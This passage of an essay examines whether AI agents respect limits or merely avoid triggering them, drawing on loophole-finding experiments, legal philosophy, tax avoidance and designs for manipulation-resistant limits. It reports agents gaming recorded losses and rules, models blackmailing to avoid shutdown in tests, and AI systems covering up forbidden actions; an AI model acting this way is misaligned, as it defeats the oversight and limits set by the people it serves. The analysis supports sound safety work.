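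Across the 32 real regulations, the trained model's plans matched 61.25 percent of the historical fixes, and 90.85 percent of its plans matched at least one fix. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this, and most of the matches seem to come from asking a capable model to maximise points under the rules. When the untrained model wrote the same number of plans in a single batch, it matched 53.75 percent of the fixes, and 84.34 percent of its plans matched at least one. In the fictional worlds, the untrained model outperformed the trained one, 60.6 percent to 52.1 percent.

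### What the simulated scores leave uncertain

A high score in SocioHack doesn't show that a plan would work in reality. The simulator recognises only listed actions and produces only consequences the researchers wrote down, so its courts, regulators and competitors respond only in ways the researchers anticipated. A plan can also match several fixes by mentioning many ideas briefly, as the airline plan did.

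Liu and colleagues also had people review a sample of the simulator's decisions about which actions a plan included, and the reviewers accepted 89.8 percent of them. The model that matched plans to fixes agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs. These checks make the matching figures fairly reliable, but they don't test whether the assumed consequences are realistic.

The experiments also tested the effect of closing loopholes. Each time a plan successfully exploited the rules, the system added a rule against it, and the model kept searching. For five of the real regulations, the researchers extended this process from 10 rounds to 100, and the model found between 12 and 65 different loopholes in each. In four of the five, exploitation became less profitable, with scores peaking early and then declining. Later plans still often used the same method in a form that satisfied the new wording,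 because the added rules tended to ban the visible form of a loophole instead of the method behind it.

Larger penalties had little effect. Multiplying every penalty by 20 delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes. This is consistent with the bond example, where manipulation was still the easiest way to avoid the penalty on recorded losses, even when that penalty was heavier.

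Refusals depended on the wording of the request, as they did with the position limit. Models often refused when Liu and colleagues told them to "hack this system and find a loophole", but almost never when asked to earn a high score under the same rules. When the model reviewed its own trained plans, it flagged 37 percent as exploitative, far below the 83 percent in Li and colleagues' test, perhaps because a plan that follows the rules looks less like misconduct than a forged p-value does.

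### Superseded models and newer results

Newer versions have replaced most of the models in these experiments, including GPT-5.4, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 (Ling and colleagues) and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 (Li and colleagues). Liu and colleagues trained only fairly small open models. Lee and colleagues included more recent models, such as GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but none of the leading closed ones.

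Newer models don't necessarily follow rules better. Li and colleagues also tested earlier versions from nine model families in the same scenarios. From the earlier version to the newer one, the violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two of these changes were statistically significant, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40 percent in version 4.1 to 62.8 percent in version 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3 percent in version 5.1 to 21.2 percent in version 5.5.

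Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a model's training matters more than its age or size for following rules. With persistence, Muse Glimmer 30B, released in August 2026, broke document rules in 76.3 percent of runs, while Qwen 3.8 27B, also from 2026 and nearly the same size, did so in 6.7 percent. GLM 5.3 had the lowest rate under persistence, at 1 percent. It still completed 94 percent of similar tasks when no rule blocked them, so inaction doesn't explain its low rate.

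*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports much better compliance. Each agent declared in advance how much it was prepared to lose on a position and could hold at most five positions at once. The study found that 97.5 percent of the total loss fell within the declared amounts, that no agent took more risk after losing money, and that the position limit was breached only once. However, the agents traded under programmed rules and a control layer, which probably enforced much of this, so the result is better evidence about the controls than about the agents, as with the repaired payment system in EAIR.

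## Respecting a constraint and merely not triggering it

A trading agent whose recorded loss has never reached its limit may have kept its real losses small, or it may have kept them out of the records. We would say it respected the limit only in the first case. But there is an argument that an optimising agent will always prefer to avoid triggering a limit, and so will respect the limit only when that happens to serve its objective better than evading it.

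### The sceptical argument

1. An optimising agent ranks its actions by how well they serve its objective.
2. A constraint affects that ranking only through its trigger.
3. Some action lowers or avoids the trigger more cheaply than any action that protects the protected quantity.
4. The agent therefore takes that action.

The recorded loss matters to the bond agent, for example, only because a shutdown would end its profits, so the agent makes the $4,000 late purchase instead of holding fewer bonds and giving up $200,000.

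The argument needs two small additional assumptions, that the agent finds the cheap action and that avoiding the limit is worth the cost. An agent that expects to earn only $1,000 in the rest of the day, for example, would accept the shutdown. Given these assumptions, the conclusion follows, and anyone who thinks an optimising agent can respect a limit has to reject a premise.

### Ranking actions or ruling them out

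Most accountants never work out how much they could make by embezzling. They seem to leave some actions out of consideration and then choose the best of the rest, which is not what premise 1 describes.

The sceptic can redescribe this behaviour as a ranking. Let *V*(*a*) be the profit from action *a*, and let *F* be the set of forbidden actions. Let *U*(*a*) equal *V*(*a*) if *a* is permitted, and some value lower than any possible profit if *a* is forbidden. An agent that maximises *U* makes the same choices as one that first discards everything in *F* and then maximises *V*, provided some permitted action is available.

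This rescues premise 1 but leaves it with very little content, because *U* can contain any rule at all. The agent's behavior depends on how it decides what belongs in *F*, so the dispute is really about premise 2. If *F* contains only actions that bring the recorded loss to $1 million, the late purchase is permitted and the agent will make it. If *F* also contains actions that make the recorded loss misleading, the agent won't.

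### Holmes's bad man

Premise 2 resembles a view of law that Oliver Wendell Holmes described in *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 lecture to law students. He advised anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a "bad man" would, someone who doesn't care about right and wrong but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. For the bad man, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does certain things, and a duty to keep a contract means only that he must pay damages if he breaks it.

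Holmes asked what difference the bad man would see between being fined for doing something and being taxed the same amount for it. Leaving criminal law aside, he could think of only two differences, both minor. One is that a contract to do something prohibited is unlawful, while a contract to do something taxed is not.

He wasn't recommending this attitude. He thought the practice of law tends to make people good, and asked his listeners to set other concerns aside only for the moment, to see the law clearly.

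An agent trained to maximise reward minus λ times recorded loss is a bad man in this sense, since it treats the limit as a tax on what the firm records. Suppose the firm adds a fine for manipulating prices. The late purchase saves the agent $196,000 compared with holding fewer bonds, so if the chance of detection is 1 percent, the fine has to exceed $19.6 million before the agent would rather reduce its position. The agent can also look for ways to make detection less likely, and so influence whether the fine is triggered.

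### Hart's internal point of view

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that theories like Holmes's leave out people who follow a rule because it is the rule. He called their attitude the *internal point of view*. Scott Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), explains it as accepting a rule as a standard of conduct. People who accept a rule intend to follow it, criticise others who don't, regard such criticism as legitimate, and say that people "ought" to comply. The bad man may follow the same rule just as regularly, but he would consider himself free to break it if he thought he could escape punishment.

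Someone can accept a rule without thinking it morally right. Shapiro points out that in Hart's account people may accept rules out of long-term self-interest, respect for tradition or a wish to do as others do, and that judges might apply the law only to collect their pay. This makes the idea of accepting a rule easier to apply to an AI agent, which wouldn't need moral convictions to treat a spending cap as a standard.

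Hart also argued that a legal system could not exist if everyone were a bad man. At least the officials must accept the rules for deciding what counts as law, or nobody would be applying law. A firm's risk limits similarly depend on staff accepting them. At JPMorgan, managers who did not accept the limits raised them or ignored breaches.

If a rule can itself be a reason, premise 2 is false as a general claim. Lee and colleagues' experiment with rules in company documents gives some evidence that this applies to AI agents. Nothing in the software enforced those rules, yet half of the models rarely broke them when not pressed to keep going. If a rule could affect an agent only through a working trigger, these rules should have had no effect.

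The sceptic can reply that the triggers came earlier. During training, developers presumably penalised behaviour like this whenever they noticed it, and the models may also have suspected a test. That is plausible, but it concedes much of the sceptic's position. Children also learn many rules through punishment, and some later follow them when no one is watching. If training can produce an agent that does the same, the constraint can affect its choices without a present trigger. How far such a habit extends beyond the situations that produced it is an empirical question.

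Hart's idea is incomplete when applied to measured limits, because an agent can accept the wrong rule. Suppose a trader sincerely accepts that "the recorded loss must stay below $1 million" and criticises colleagues who exceed it, but props up the price of the bonds at the close to keep the recorded loss under the limit. That trader has taken the internal point of view towards the trigger, whereas respecting the constraint requires accepting a rule about the loss itself.

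### Whether avoidance is always cheaper

Premise 3 is about costs, and it is false for some limits. Suppose the firm values the bonds at the price an independent dealer would pay, and deceiving the dealer would cost $300,000. Holding a third as many bonds would then be the cheaper way to stay under the limit, so even a bad man would do it.

But the sceptic needs only one easy way round, which could be through the prices, the accounts, the timing or a risk that nobody measures. The firm has to make all of them hard. How hard they are also depends on the agent's skill. In Li and colleagues' school scenario, only one of the two gpt-oss models found the adjustable pass mark. So even if premise 3 is false for today's agent, it may be true for its replacement under the same limit.

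### A criterion of respect

On one view, an agent respects a constraint if its reason for choosing an act would never be that the act lowers the trigger while leaving the protected quantity unchanged. The test is whether the agent would still choose the act if it no longer lowered the trigger but had all its other effects. The earlier question of whether an agent would buy the same bonds under another valuation method is an example of this test.

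The criterion applies to splitting and unmeasured risks if we compare the act with a more straightforward way of doing the same thing, such as holding all the bonds in one account. If the agent opened a second account only to keep each recorded loss under the limit, it did not respect the limit.

But this criterion is too easy to meet. An agent that ignores its limit and openly exceeds it would pass, because it has not lowered any trigger. The Q-learning agent described earlier would also pass, even though the limit gives it no reason to hold fewer bonds. Indifference to a limit is useful to a supervisor who wants to keep an off switch working, but it is not respect. The criterion must therefore also require the agent to treat the limit as a reason to restrict the protected quantity.

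Mixed motives are also a problem, because an agent with two sufficient reasons for an act would choose it even if one of them disappeared, and so passes the test. Language models are good at producing second reasons, and their explanations are weak evidence of which reason mattered. Changing the circumstances and observing what the agent does gives better evidence. The models in ODCV-Bench mostly classified their own violations as intentional when asked afterwards, so an agent's ability to recognise a violation doesn't show that it respects the constraint.

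### A real hedge just before the check

Suppose the firm limits how much the position would lose if the bond's price fell by $1. Ten minutes before the daily check, the agent buys a contract that pays out if the price falls, which cuts the potential loss from $1 million to $500,000. It buys the contract only because the check is coming.

The act respects the limit despite its suspicious timing, because the firm's real exposure fell by the same half as the measured one, and the limit exists to get traders to reduce their exposure. Wanting to lower the measured exposure does no harm when the agent does it by making the firm safer. If the contract expires soon after the check, whether the act respects the limit depends on the hours in which the firm wants protection, as it does with bonds sold at 4:45 p.m. and bought back in the morning.

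### Tax planning, avoidance and evasion

Tax law has long dealt with similar cases. *Tax evasion* is a crime and usually involves hiding or misreporting income. *Tax avoidance* means arranging one's affairs so that a truthful return shows less tax due. Kerviel's fictitious trades at Société Générale were closer to evasion, while the sale before the 5 p.m. check is closer to avoidance.

Legislatures intend some tax avoidance. A person who pays $5,000 into a pension solely to reduce a tax bill has lowered their taxable income, which is the trigger. But the legislature offered the relief to get people to save, and this person has saved. They would fail the test only if the protected quantity were simply government revenue. The test therefore has to use the purpose of the whole rule, including its exceptions.

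In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court considered a scheme to reduce tax. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares she wanted to sell. If the company had distributed them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it a few days later so that the shares came to her. On paper this was a corporate reorganisation, which the law taxed more lightly. The court accepted that people may use lawful means to reduce their taxes, but held that this was not a reorganisation in the sense Congress had intended, because the second company had no business to do.

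Congress wrote a version of this approach into law in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must also have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The criterion of respect also considers effect and reason, but it is more lenient. An act fails only if it has no matching effect on the protected quantity and the agent chose it for its effect on the trigger. The hedge bought just before the check would fail a test modelled on the statute, because it was bought only to pass the check. The lenient criterion is better for a risk limit, because the firm wants the limit to be a reason to hedge.

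The comparison is limited, though, because a tax usually puts a price on an activity, while a constraint bars an outcome. Someone who responds only to the price has done nothing wrong, so the bad man's attitude is more acceptable towards a tax than towards a loss limit, even though he can't see the difference himself.

### When the threshold is the whole point

Suppose a country exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees from a reporting rule, and a company that could use more staff stays at 49 only because of the threshold. It really is a small company, and the law exempts small companies, so it qualifies for the exemption. Justice Holmes wrote in *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916) that someone on the lawful side of a line is no worse off legally for making full use of what the law permits.

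For some rules, the trigger and the protected quantity are the same thing. A filing deadline has to be set at some time, such as midnight, and a person who files at 11:59 p.m. has not defeated its purpose. The only way to change the trigger without changing the protected quantity is to falsify the record, for example by resetting the clock. The company with 49 employees is a less clear case if it gets another 30 workers through an agency. Its employee count is correct, but whether it is still small depends on why the law exempts small companies.

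The legal scholar Leo Katz goes further and defends some uses of loopholes whose results look like what the law forbids. In *Ill-Gotten Gains* (1996), he argues that in ordinary morality, it also matters how a result comes about. Many legal systems let a patient refuse life-saving treatment but forbid a doctor to give a lethal injection. A patient who wants to die and refuses treatment is not cheating, although the result is the same as that of the forbidden injection. In *Why the Law Is So Perverse* (2011), Katz adds that loopholes arise because law has to combine several considerations that can conflict, for reasons related to the paradoxes of voting. If he is right, we can't assume that every gap is a drafting mistake.

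Katz's argument is a good objection to treating every loophole as disrespect, but it is weaker as a defence of the bond agent. The law is supposed to leave citizens some room to pursue their own interests. An agent trading with its firm's money is there to serve the firm, so it has no similar claim to use gaps in the firm's limits against the firm. The argument has more force when the agent acts for a client under someone else's rules, as a tax adviser does.

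### When the purpose is in dispute

The criterion can't be applied until someone says what the constraint protects. Suppose a firm limits its agent to 500,000 bonds. The trading desk thinks the limit is meant to restrict losses, so in its view holding a million bonds with a good hedge would respect it. The risk department thinks the limit is meant to stop the firm from owning more of a thinly traded bond than it could sell, and a hedge against price falls doesn't help with that.

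An agent that acts on its own theory of a constraint's purpose may be wrong about that purpose. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes an agent that is approved to renew a contract with a named supplier and finds a cheaper seller. Buying from the cheaper seller would save money and stay within the card's spending limit, but nobody has approved that seller. So respecting a constraint can't mean replacing its wording with a guess about its purpose. When the wording and the purpose seem to conflict, an agent that respects the constraint would follow the stricter reading or ask whoever set it.

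You can check whether an agent interprets a rule in good faith by reversing who gains from each reading. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, did this with ambiguous tax laws. In one example, the rate depends on whether the client "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity". The client lives elsewhere, is unmarried and has donated. The client meets the condition if "lives in Texas and is married" is grouped together, but not if "is married or has donated to charity" is.

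| Reading | Condition met? | Tax if meeting it means 30% and not meeting it 10% | Tax with the rates reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Texas and married) or donated | Yes | 30% | 10% |
| Texas and (married or donated) | No | 10% | 30% |

An honest interpreter may prefer either reading, but it should keep to that reading when the rates are swapped. If it switches, it is choosing the reading that gives the result it wants. Choi and colleagues ran the same test with the rules of a card game and found that Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the models most inclined to exploit these ambiguities. A firm could test its own agent by asking it what a limit is for, once when the narrow reading helps the agent and once when it hurts.

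### Why people and models use loopholes

People learn to exploit loopholes early. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found that the behaviour was common and varied. *Loopholes*, a workshop paper that also draws on a survey of parents, reports that it emerges at around age five or six. Bridgers and colleagues propose that it arises when two people's goals conflict and there is pressure to cooperate. A child who doesn't want to do something but can't openly refuse has a reason to misunderstand on purpose.

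*Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that both adults and children expect milder consequences for using a loophole than for refusing outright. The study itself found that a moral violation makes such deliberate misunderstandings worse.

Choi and colleagues put language models in the same kind of conflict. Each model had between 10 and 10,000 objects, such as gold rings, and instructions to keep as many as possible but to comply with the user. When the user asked for "some" of them, giving exactly one counted as using the loophole. Llama-3.1-70B did this in 318 of 480 trials, even though, when asked, it always correctly said that the user wanted more than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also often gave one, while models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave more.

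The models that used the loophole did so whether the objects were cheap or expensive, and even when they had 10,000 to spare. Choi and colleagues would expect a person to be more generous with things of little value. The models' behaviour looks more like a fixed way of resolving the conflict than a calculation of what the loophole was worth.

The model had also been told to keep as many rings as it could, and giving away one ring satisfied the wording of both instructions, so the result does not show plain disrespect for the user. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. But a firm creates the same kind of situation when it gives its agent a demanding target and a limit, and tells it to satisfy both.

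If Bridgers and colleagues' explanation carries over to AI agents, developers who punish open violations but keep the target unchanged may get more disguised violations. Econ-SafeBench provides tentative evidence for this, since some models that never exceeded a position limit when asked to did so often when given only a return target. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction directly. A test could give agents an acceptable way to report that they can't meet the target within the limit, and measure whether they then use fewer loopholes.

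### Training for respect

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed experiments on whether training can change how a model treats such conflicts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests using fictional dilemmas in which a model could serve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in an average of 22 percent of cases across three types of dilemma.

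They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated new examples in which the assistant also explained its decision in terms of its values, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. The assistant acted correctly in both sets, so the explanations probably caused the further drop.

A third set of examples was less like the test. In these, a user asked for advice about a dilemma of their own, where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. This worked as well as the best near-copies of the test with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers was essential. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude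 rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19 percent. (The constitution is a document in which Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends for Claude, while acknowledging that Claude may not always live up to them.)

Training on near-copies of the test also lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving the results of separate audits, which Kutasov and colleagues warn makes misalignment harder to detect. A developer who trains on the test is in the same position as the bond agent. The test score is the trigger, and the model's general behaviour is what the constraint is meant to protect.

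These results fit Hart's idea that following a rule for a reason differs from merely conforming to it. They don't show that the model has anything like an internal point of view, because the explanations in the training examples were part of the answers to the user, and the researchers measured the model's behavior. The researchers also say they would not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training encourages that.

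Jack Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts agree that training on near-copies of a test generalises poorly, but Lindsey expects less from better methods than Kutasov and colleagues do. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Lindsey describes more recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents show that the training was not enough, but they don't show how the same models would have behaved without it.

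Evidence from other experiments is also mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and that the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that in one model, the effects of training on documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and that documents about aligned and misaligned AIs led to similar scores in realistic tests. The documents and models differed between the two studies, so each result could be right for its own setting.

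Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, are more optimistic. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers already knew how to measure these problems.

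None of these studies tested numerical limits, and Ling and colleagues' results suggest that an agent that behaves well under one numerical limit may not behave well under another.

Firms limit the recorded loss because they don't know the true loss at every moment, and this also makes it hard to train an agent to respect the limit. If developers see only the recorded loss, they will reward an agent that props up the price as much as one that holds fewer bonds. In a simulated market, they know the true loss and can reward the agent for keeping it low. But the agent will then trade in markets where nobody can check the true loss, so success in the simulator is weak evidence that it will respect limits there unless it also behaves well under kinds of limits it never trained on.

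## Designing limits that an agent cannot cheaply move or avoid

Because training can't yet guarantee that an agent will respect a limit, a firm also needs limits that work even if it doesn't. The bond agent could stay under its loss limit by making a late purchase for about $4,000, or by holding a third as many bonds and giving up $200,000 of expected profit. If every way round the limit cost more than $200,000, the agent would hold fewer bonds whether or not it respected the limit. The designer therefore has to make the cheapest way round the limit expensive without making honest trading too expensive.

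### Measure something the agent cannot set

A count of bonds is harder to influence than an estimate of their value. The late purchase raises the recorded price, but it also adds 2,000 bonds to the count, which brings the agent closer to a cap on position size. A cap on *gross exposure*, the total of everything the agent has bought or sold short, removes the benefit of favorable prices, favorable risk models and trades at the close.

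However, a gross cap gives no credit for hedging, which made one awkward to set for Société Générale's legitimate trading in large offsetting positions.

A firm that needs to limit losses can take its prices from someone the agent doesn't influence, as JPMorgan's Investment Bank did with its outside pricing service. Tax records provide evidence that independent reporting matters. In *Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities*, Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues (2024) studied a French reform that reduced what people below a certain level of wealth had to report for the wealth tax. Reported wealth fell sharply, and its annual growth was on average 20 percent lower among the taxpayers affected, apparently because evasion had become easier.

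Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found a related pattern in Pakistan, where the self-employed clustered more heavily than wage earners just below tax thresholds. Employers report most wages to the tax authority, but nobody independently reports self-employment income. This is weaker evidence, because wage earners also have less freedom to change how much they work.

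An AI agent may control the records that its limits depend on. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns about agents that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. A rule that the agent may pay only approved suppliers does little if the agent can approve a new one. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a proposed protocol for agents that make cryptocurrency payments, addresses a similar problem by separating the agent from the program that signs its payments. The signing program reads the recipient and amount from the transaction itself and ignores the agent's description of them.

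### Leave a margin

Even a good measurement usually leaves the agent some influence. The firm can allow for this by stopping early.

Let *Q* be the true loss, *M* the recorded loss and *L* the largest true loss the firm will accept. Suppose the agent can make the record understate the loss by at most δ, so that *Q* ≤ *M* + δ. If the firm stops trading when *M* reaches *L* − δ, then *M* is below *L* − δ whenever trading continues, so the true loss is below *L*. The drawback is that an agent with accurate records has to stop at a true loss of *L* − δ, even though the firm would accept a loss of *L*.

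In the bond example, dealers bid $97.50 and ask $99.50. If the agent may choose any price in that range, it can hide up to $2 of loss per bond, measured against the bid price. The table shows the threshold the firm would need to keep the loss, measured at the bid price, within $1 million.

| Bonds held | δ | Threshold for the recorded loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 250,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
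| 500,000 | $1 million | $0 |
| 1,000,000 | $2 million | A recorded profit of $1 million |

With 500,000 bonds the agent couldn't trade at all unless its records showed a profit. A margin is therefore practical only if the firm also caps the position. A better measurement would also allow a smaller margin. If the firm narrowed the agent's choice of price from a $2 range to a 50-cent range, an agent with 250,000 bonds would get back $375,000 of room.

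The margin must cover everything the agent could do, including combinations such as a flattering price and a late purchase. Past errors are a poor guide, because an agent that has never needed to influence the record may have left no large errors in it. The firm must also re-estimate δ when it replaces the agent with a more capable one.

If δ has no bound, no threshold works. An agent that can edit the price file can produce any reading, so if the firm allows trading at even one reading, the agent can trade whatever the true loss is. The firm then has to change the measurement or take away the agent's access to it.

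Margins also give honest agents a new reason to start influencing the record. The firm sets the threshold as if the agent were hiding δ, so an agent that hides nothing has less room than one that does.

A limit also needs a margin when an action's size is known only afterward. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which AI agents overran their budgets, explains that the cost of a call to a language model depends on how much text the model produces. Tools that check the budget only after each call therefore let one call overshoot it. The suggested remedy is to reserve a cautious estimate of the cost before each call. If an agent has spent $95 of $100 and the next call could cost up to $8, the system blocks the call, even though it might have cost only $3.

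### Count everything done for the same owner

To prevent an agent from splitting its activity to stay under a limit, the firm has to add up activity across accounts, days and agents. EAIR's repaired payment system did this for one customer's compensation. Adding up activity is harder when an agent can create helpers.

AESP deducts a helper's limit from its parent's remaining budget. An agent with $500 left that creates a helper with a $200 limit keeps $300 for itself, so it can't increase the total by creating more helpers. The owner must also sign each helper's authorisation.

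The protocol keeps a separate limit for each currency and doesn't convert between them, so an agent with limits worth $500 in each of three currencies can spend a total of $1,500. It also can't detect when agents with different owners work together. Wang specifies how to test the protocol but reports no results yet.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes two further problems. Organisations have to decide whether a helper's violations count against the agent that created it. And if an agent writes a program and runs it as a single step, a check on each step can't detect what happens inside the program. One fix is to run the program in an isolated environment that treats each request the program makes to the operating system as a separate step.

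With a shared total, one careless agent can use up the allowance of all the others. The firm can reserve part of the total for each agent, but then some of it will go unused.

### Check the value that takes effect

A correct check can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. In one test in *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), an agent with $20 of exposure and a $100 cap tried to add $60, which would have brought the total to $80. Before the action took effect, the existing exposure rose to $45 and the cap fell to $80, so the same action would have brought the total to $105, which was over the new cap. A system that relied on the earlier check let it through. Checking an action again at the moment it takes effect added about 3 milliseconds, while the model's own reasoning took half a second or more.

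Someone can also exploit this gap on purpose. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a web page that shows a payment to Alice and switches the recipient after a person clicks "Approve". The defence is to record the approved recipient and amount, then compare them with the request that leaves the browser.

An agent can also overspend by making two requests at once. If it has $100 left and makes two requests for $80, both can pass the budget check before the system deducts either. AESP prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the money for one request before it handles the next.

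A late check can block harmless actions if it is too crude. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and Yao (2026) describe an agent that wants to put a validated copy of some data into use. A guard that refuses whenever the record has changed will block the agent after a routine audit note, while one that checks whether the data still count as valid will block it only after a failed validation. But the more precise guard depends on the designer to list every fact that matters.

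The check also has to cover every way of performing the action. *CONTINUITY* (2026) lists direct software calls, browser automation and shell commands among the paths that designers need to route through the check. When the researchers switched off the check on an alternative path in their prototype, an action went through on that path even though the checks on the normal path still worked. Knight's limit failed for a similar reason, since nothing connected it to the orders.

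### Combine limits that fail in different ways

Suppose the firm gives the bond agent three limits:

- a gross cap of 500,000 bonds, bought or sold short
- a loss limit of $1 million a day
- a stress test, under which the agent may lose at most $10 million if every bond falls by $15 and any insurance it has sold has to pay out

The table shows which limits would stop five courses of action.

| What the agent does | Gross cap | Loss limit | Stress test |
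| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds 1 million bonds and props up the closing price | Stops it | Misses it | Stops it |
| Sells insurance that would cost $19.9 million in a rare crash | Misses it | Misses it until the crash | Stops it |
| Buys 3 million of one bond and sells short 3 million of a similar one | Stops it | Misses it on an ordinary day | Misses it |
| Holds 400,000 bonds, which really fall by $3 | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
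| Holds 500,000 bonds in each of two accounts with separate limits, and the price falls to $98.50 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The insurance avoids the gross cap because it isn't a bond. The two offsetting positions pass the stress test because the test moves both prices by the same amount, so the gain on one cancels the loss on the other. The positions could still lose a lot if the two prices moved apart.

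Dropping any of the three limits would let through one of the first four courses. The split accounts get around all three because every limit relies on the same incomplete list of accounts. Adding a fourth limit for each account wouldn't help much, but applying the existing limits to the whole firm would.

Multiplying the failure rates of several limits overstates how well they protect against an optimising agent. If three limits each miss 10 percent of honest errors independently, together they will miss one error in a thousand. But an optimising agent looks for a course of action that all three miss, and it needs to find only one.

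More limits also mean more interruptions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that when many policies each assign a small risk to the same action, the combined score can block it even if no single policy would have. The strictness of a set of limits also depends on how they combine. The bond agent must satisfy all three of its limits, whereas AESP approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it. AESP's rule is useful for giving an agent separate allowances for different suppliers, but a single broad policy can allow payments that several strict ones would not.

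### Replace a cliff with a slope

The threat of a shutdown gives an agent the most reason to influence its recorded loss when the loss is near the threshold. Tax systems show how people respond to similar thresholds. Kleven and Waseem studied Pakistani tax returns from 2006 to 2008, when moving into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's entire income. For example, if the rate rose from 5 to 7 percent above 500,000 rupees, someone who earned 500,001 rupees would owe about 10,000 rupees more in tax than someone who earned 500,000.

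The self-employed clustered sharply below every such threshold, which Kleven and Waseem call a *notch*. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule without these jumps, in which only the marginal rate changed. The clustering disappeared where the reform removed a notch, and the new schedule produced no statistically significant clustering of its own.

Each notch has a range of incomes just above it where people could keep more money by earning less. About 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed in those ranges did not respond to this incentive. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to inattention and poor understanding of the tax system, and estimate that without such obstacles the clustering would have been 10 times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. An AI agent that reads its limits and calculates the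 consequences would probably behave more like the people who responded.

British businesses must register for value added tax (VAT) once their turnover passes a threshold, which was £85,000 in 2021–22. According to official figures in *The VAT cliff edge*, 21,752 businesses that year had a turnover within £1,000 below the threshold, and only 10,096 were within £1,000 above it. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official budget forecaster, estimated in *The impact of the frozen VAT registration threshold* that 23,000 firms were holding down their turnover in 2017–18, and forecast that 44,000 would do so by 2025–26.

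Clustering doesn't prove that anyone falsified a figure. Kleven and Waseem estimate that about two thirds of the response among Pakistani wage earners was a real change in earnings. Similarly, an agent that always stops just short of its loss limit may be complying.

In the bond example, the firm could replace the cliff with a slope, steadily reducing the allowed position from full at no recorded loss to zero at a loss of $1 million. Suppose the agent expects to earn $300,000 in the rest of the day with its full position, and proportionally less with a smaller one. Under the cliff, lowering the recorded loss from $1,010,000 to $990,000 is worth $300,000. Under the slope, lowering it by $20,000 is worth at most 2 percent as much, or $6,000. More generally, if the slope covers a range of width *w* and the profit at stake is *B*, lowering the recorded loss by *x* within that range is worth *Bx*/*w*.

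The slope is much less effective against large, cheap manipulation. The late purchase lowers the recorded loss from $1.5 million to $500,000, which would let the agent keep half of its position. Keeping that half is worth $150,000, and the purchase still costs only about $4,000. The slope also gives the agent a small reason to influence the record at every level of loss, and it restricts honest agents much earlier.

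A milder change is to warn the user before a limit takes effect. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) gives an example of a spending rule that emails the user at 90 percent of a monthly allowance and blocks further use at 100 percent. The warning helps an honest user plan, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to avoid the block, and it shows an agent how much of the allowance is left.

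### Keep the threshold secret or random

An agent can't aim just below a threshold it doesn't know. But if the threshold is fixed and the agent can see which requests the system refuses, it can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. Ten attempts narrow a range of $1 million to less than $1,000.

Drawing a new threshold each day prevents this. Suppose the firm picks it at random between $600,000 and $1 million. Lowering the recorded loss by $20,000 within that range reduces the chance of a shutdown by 5 percentage points. If $300,000 is at stake, that reduction is worth $15,000 on average. For an agent that cares only about its average reward, a random threshold therefore works like a penalty that rises steadily over the same range.

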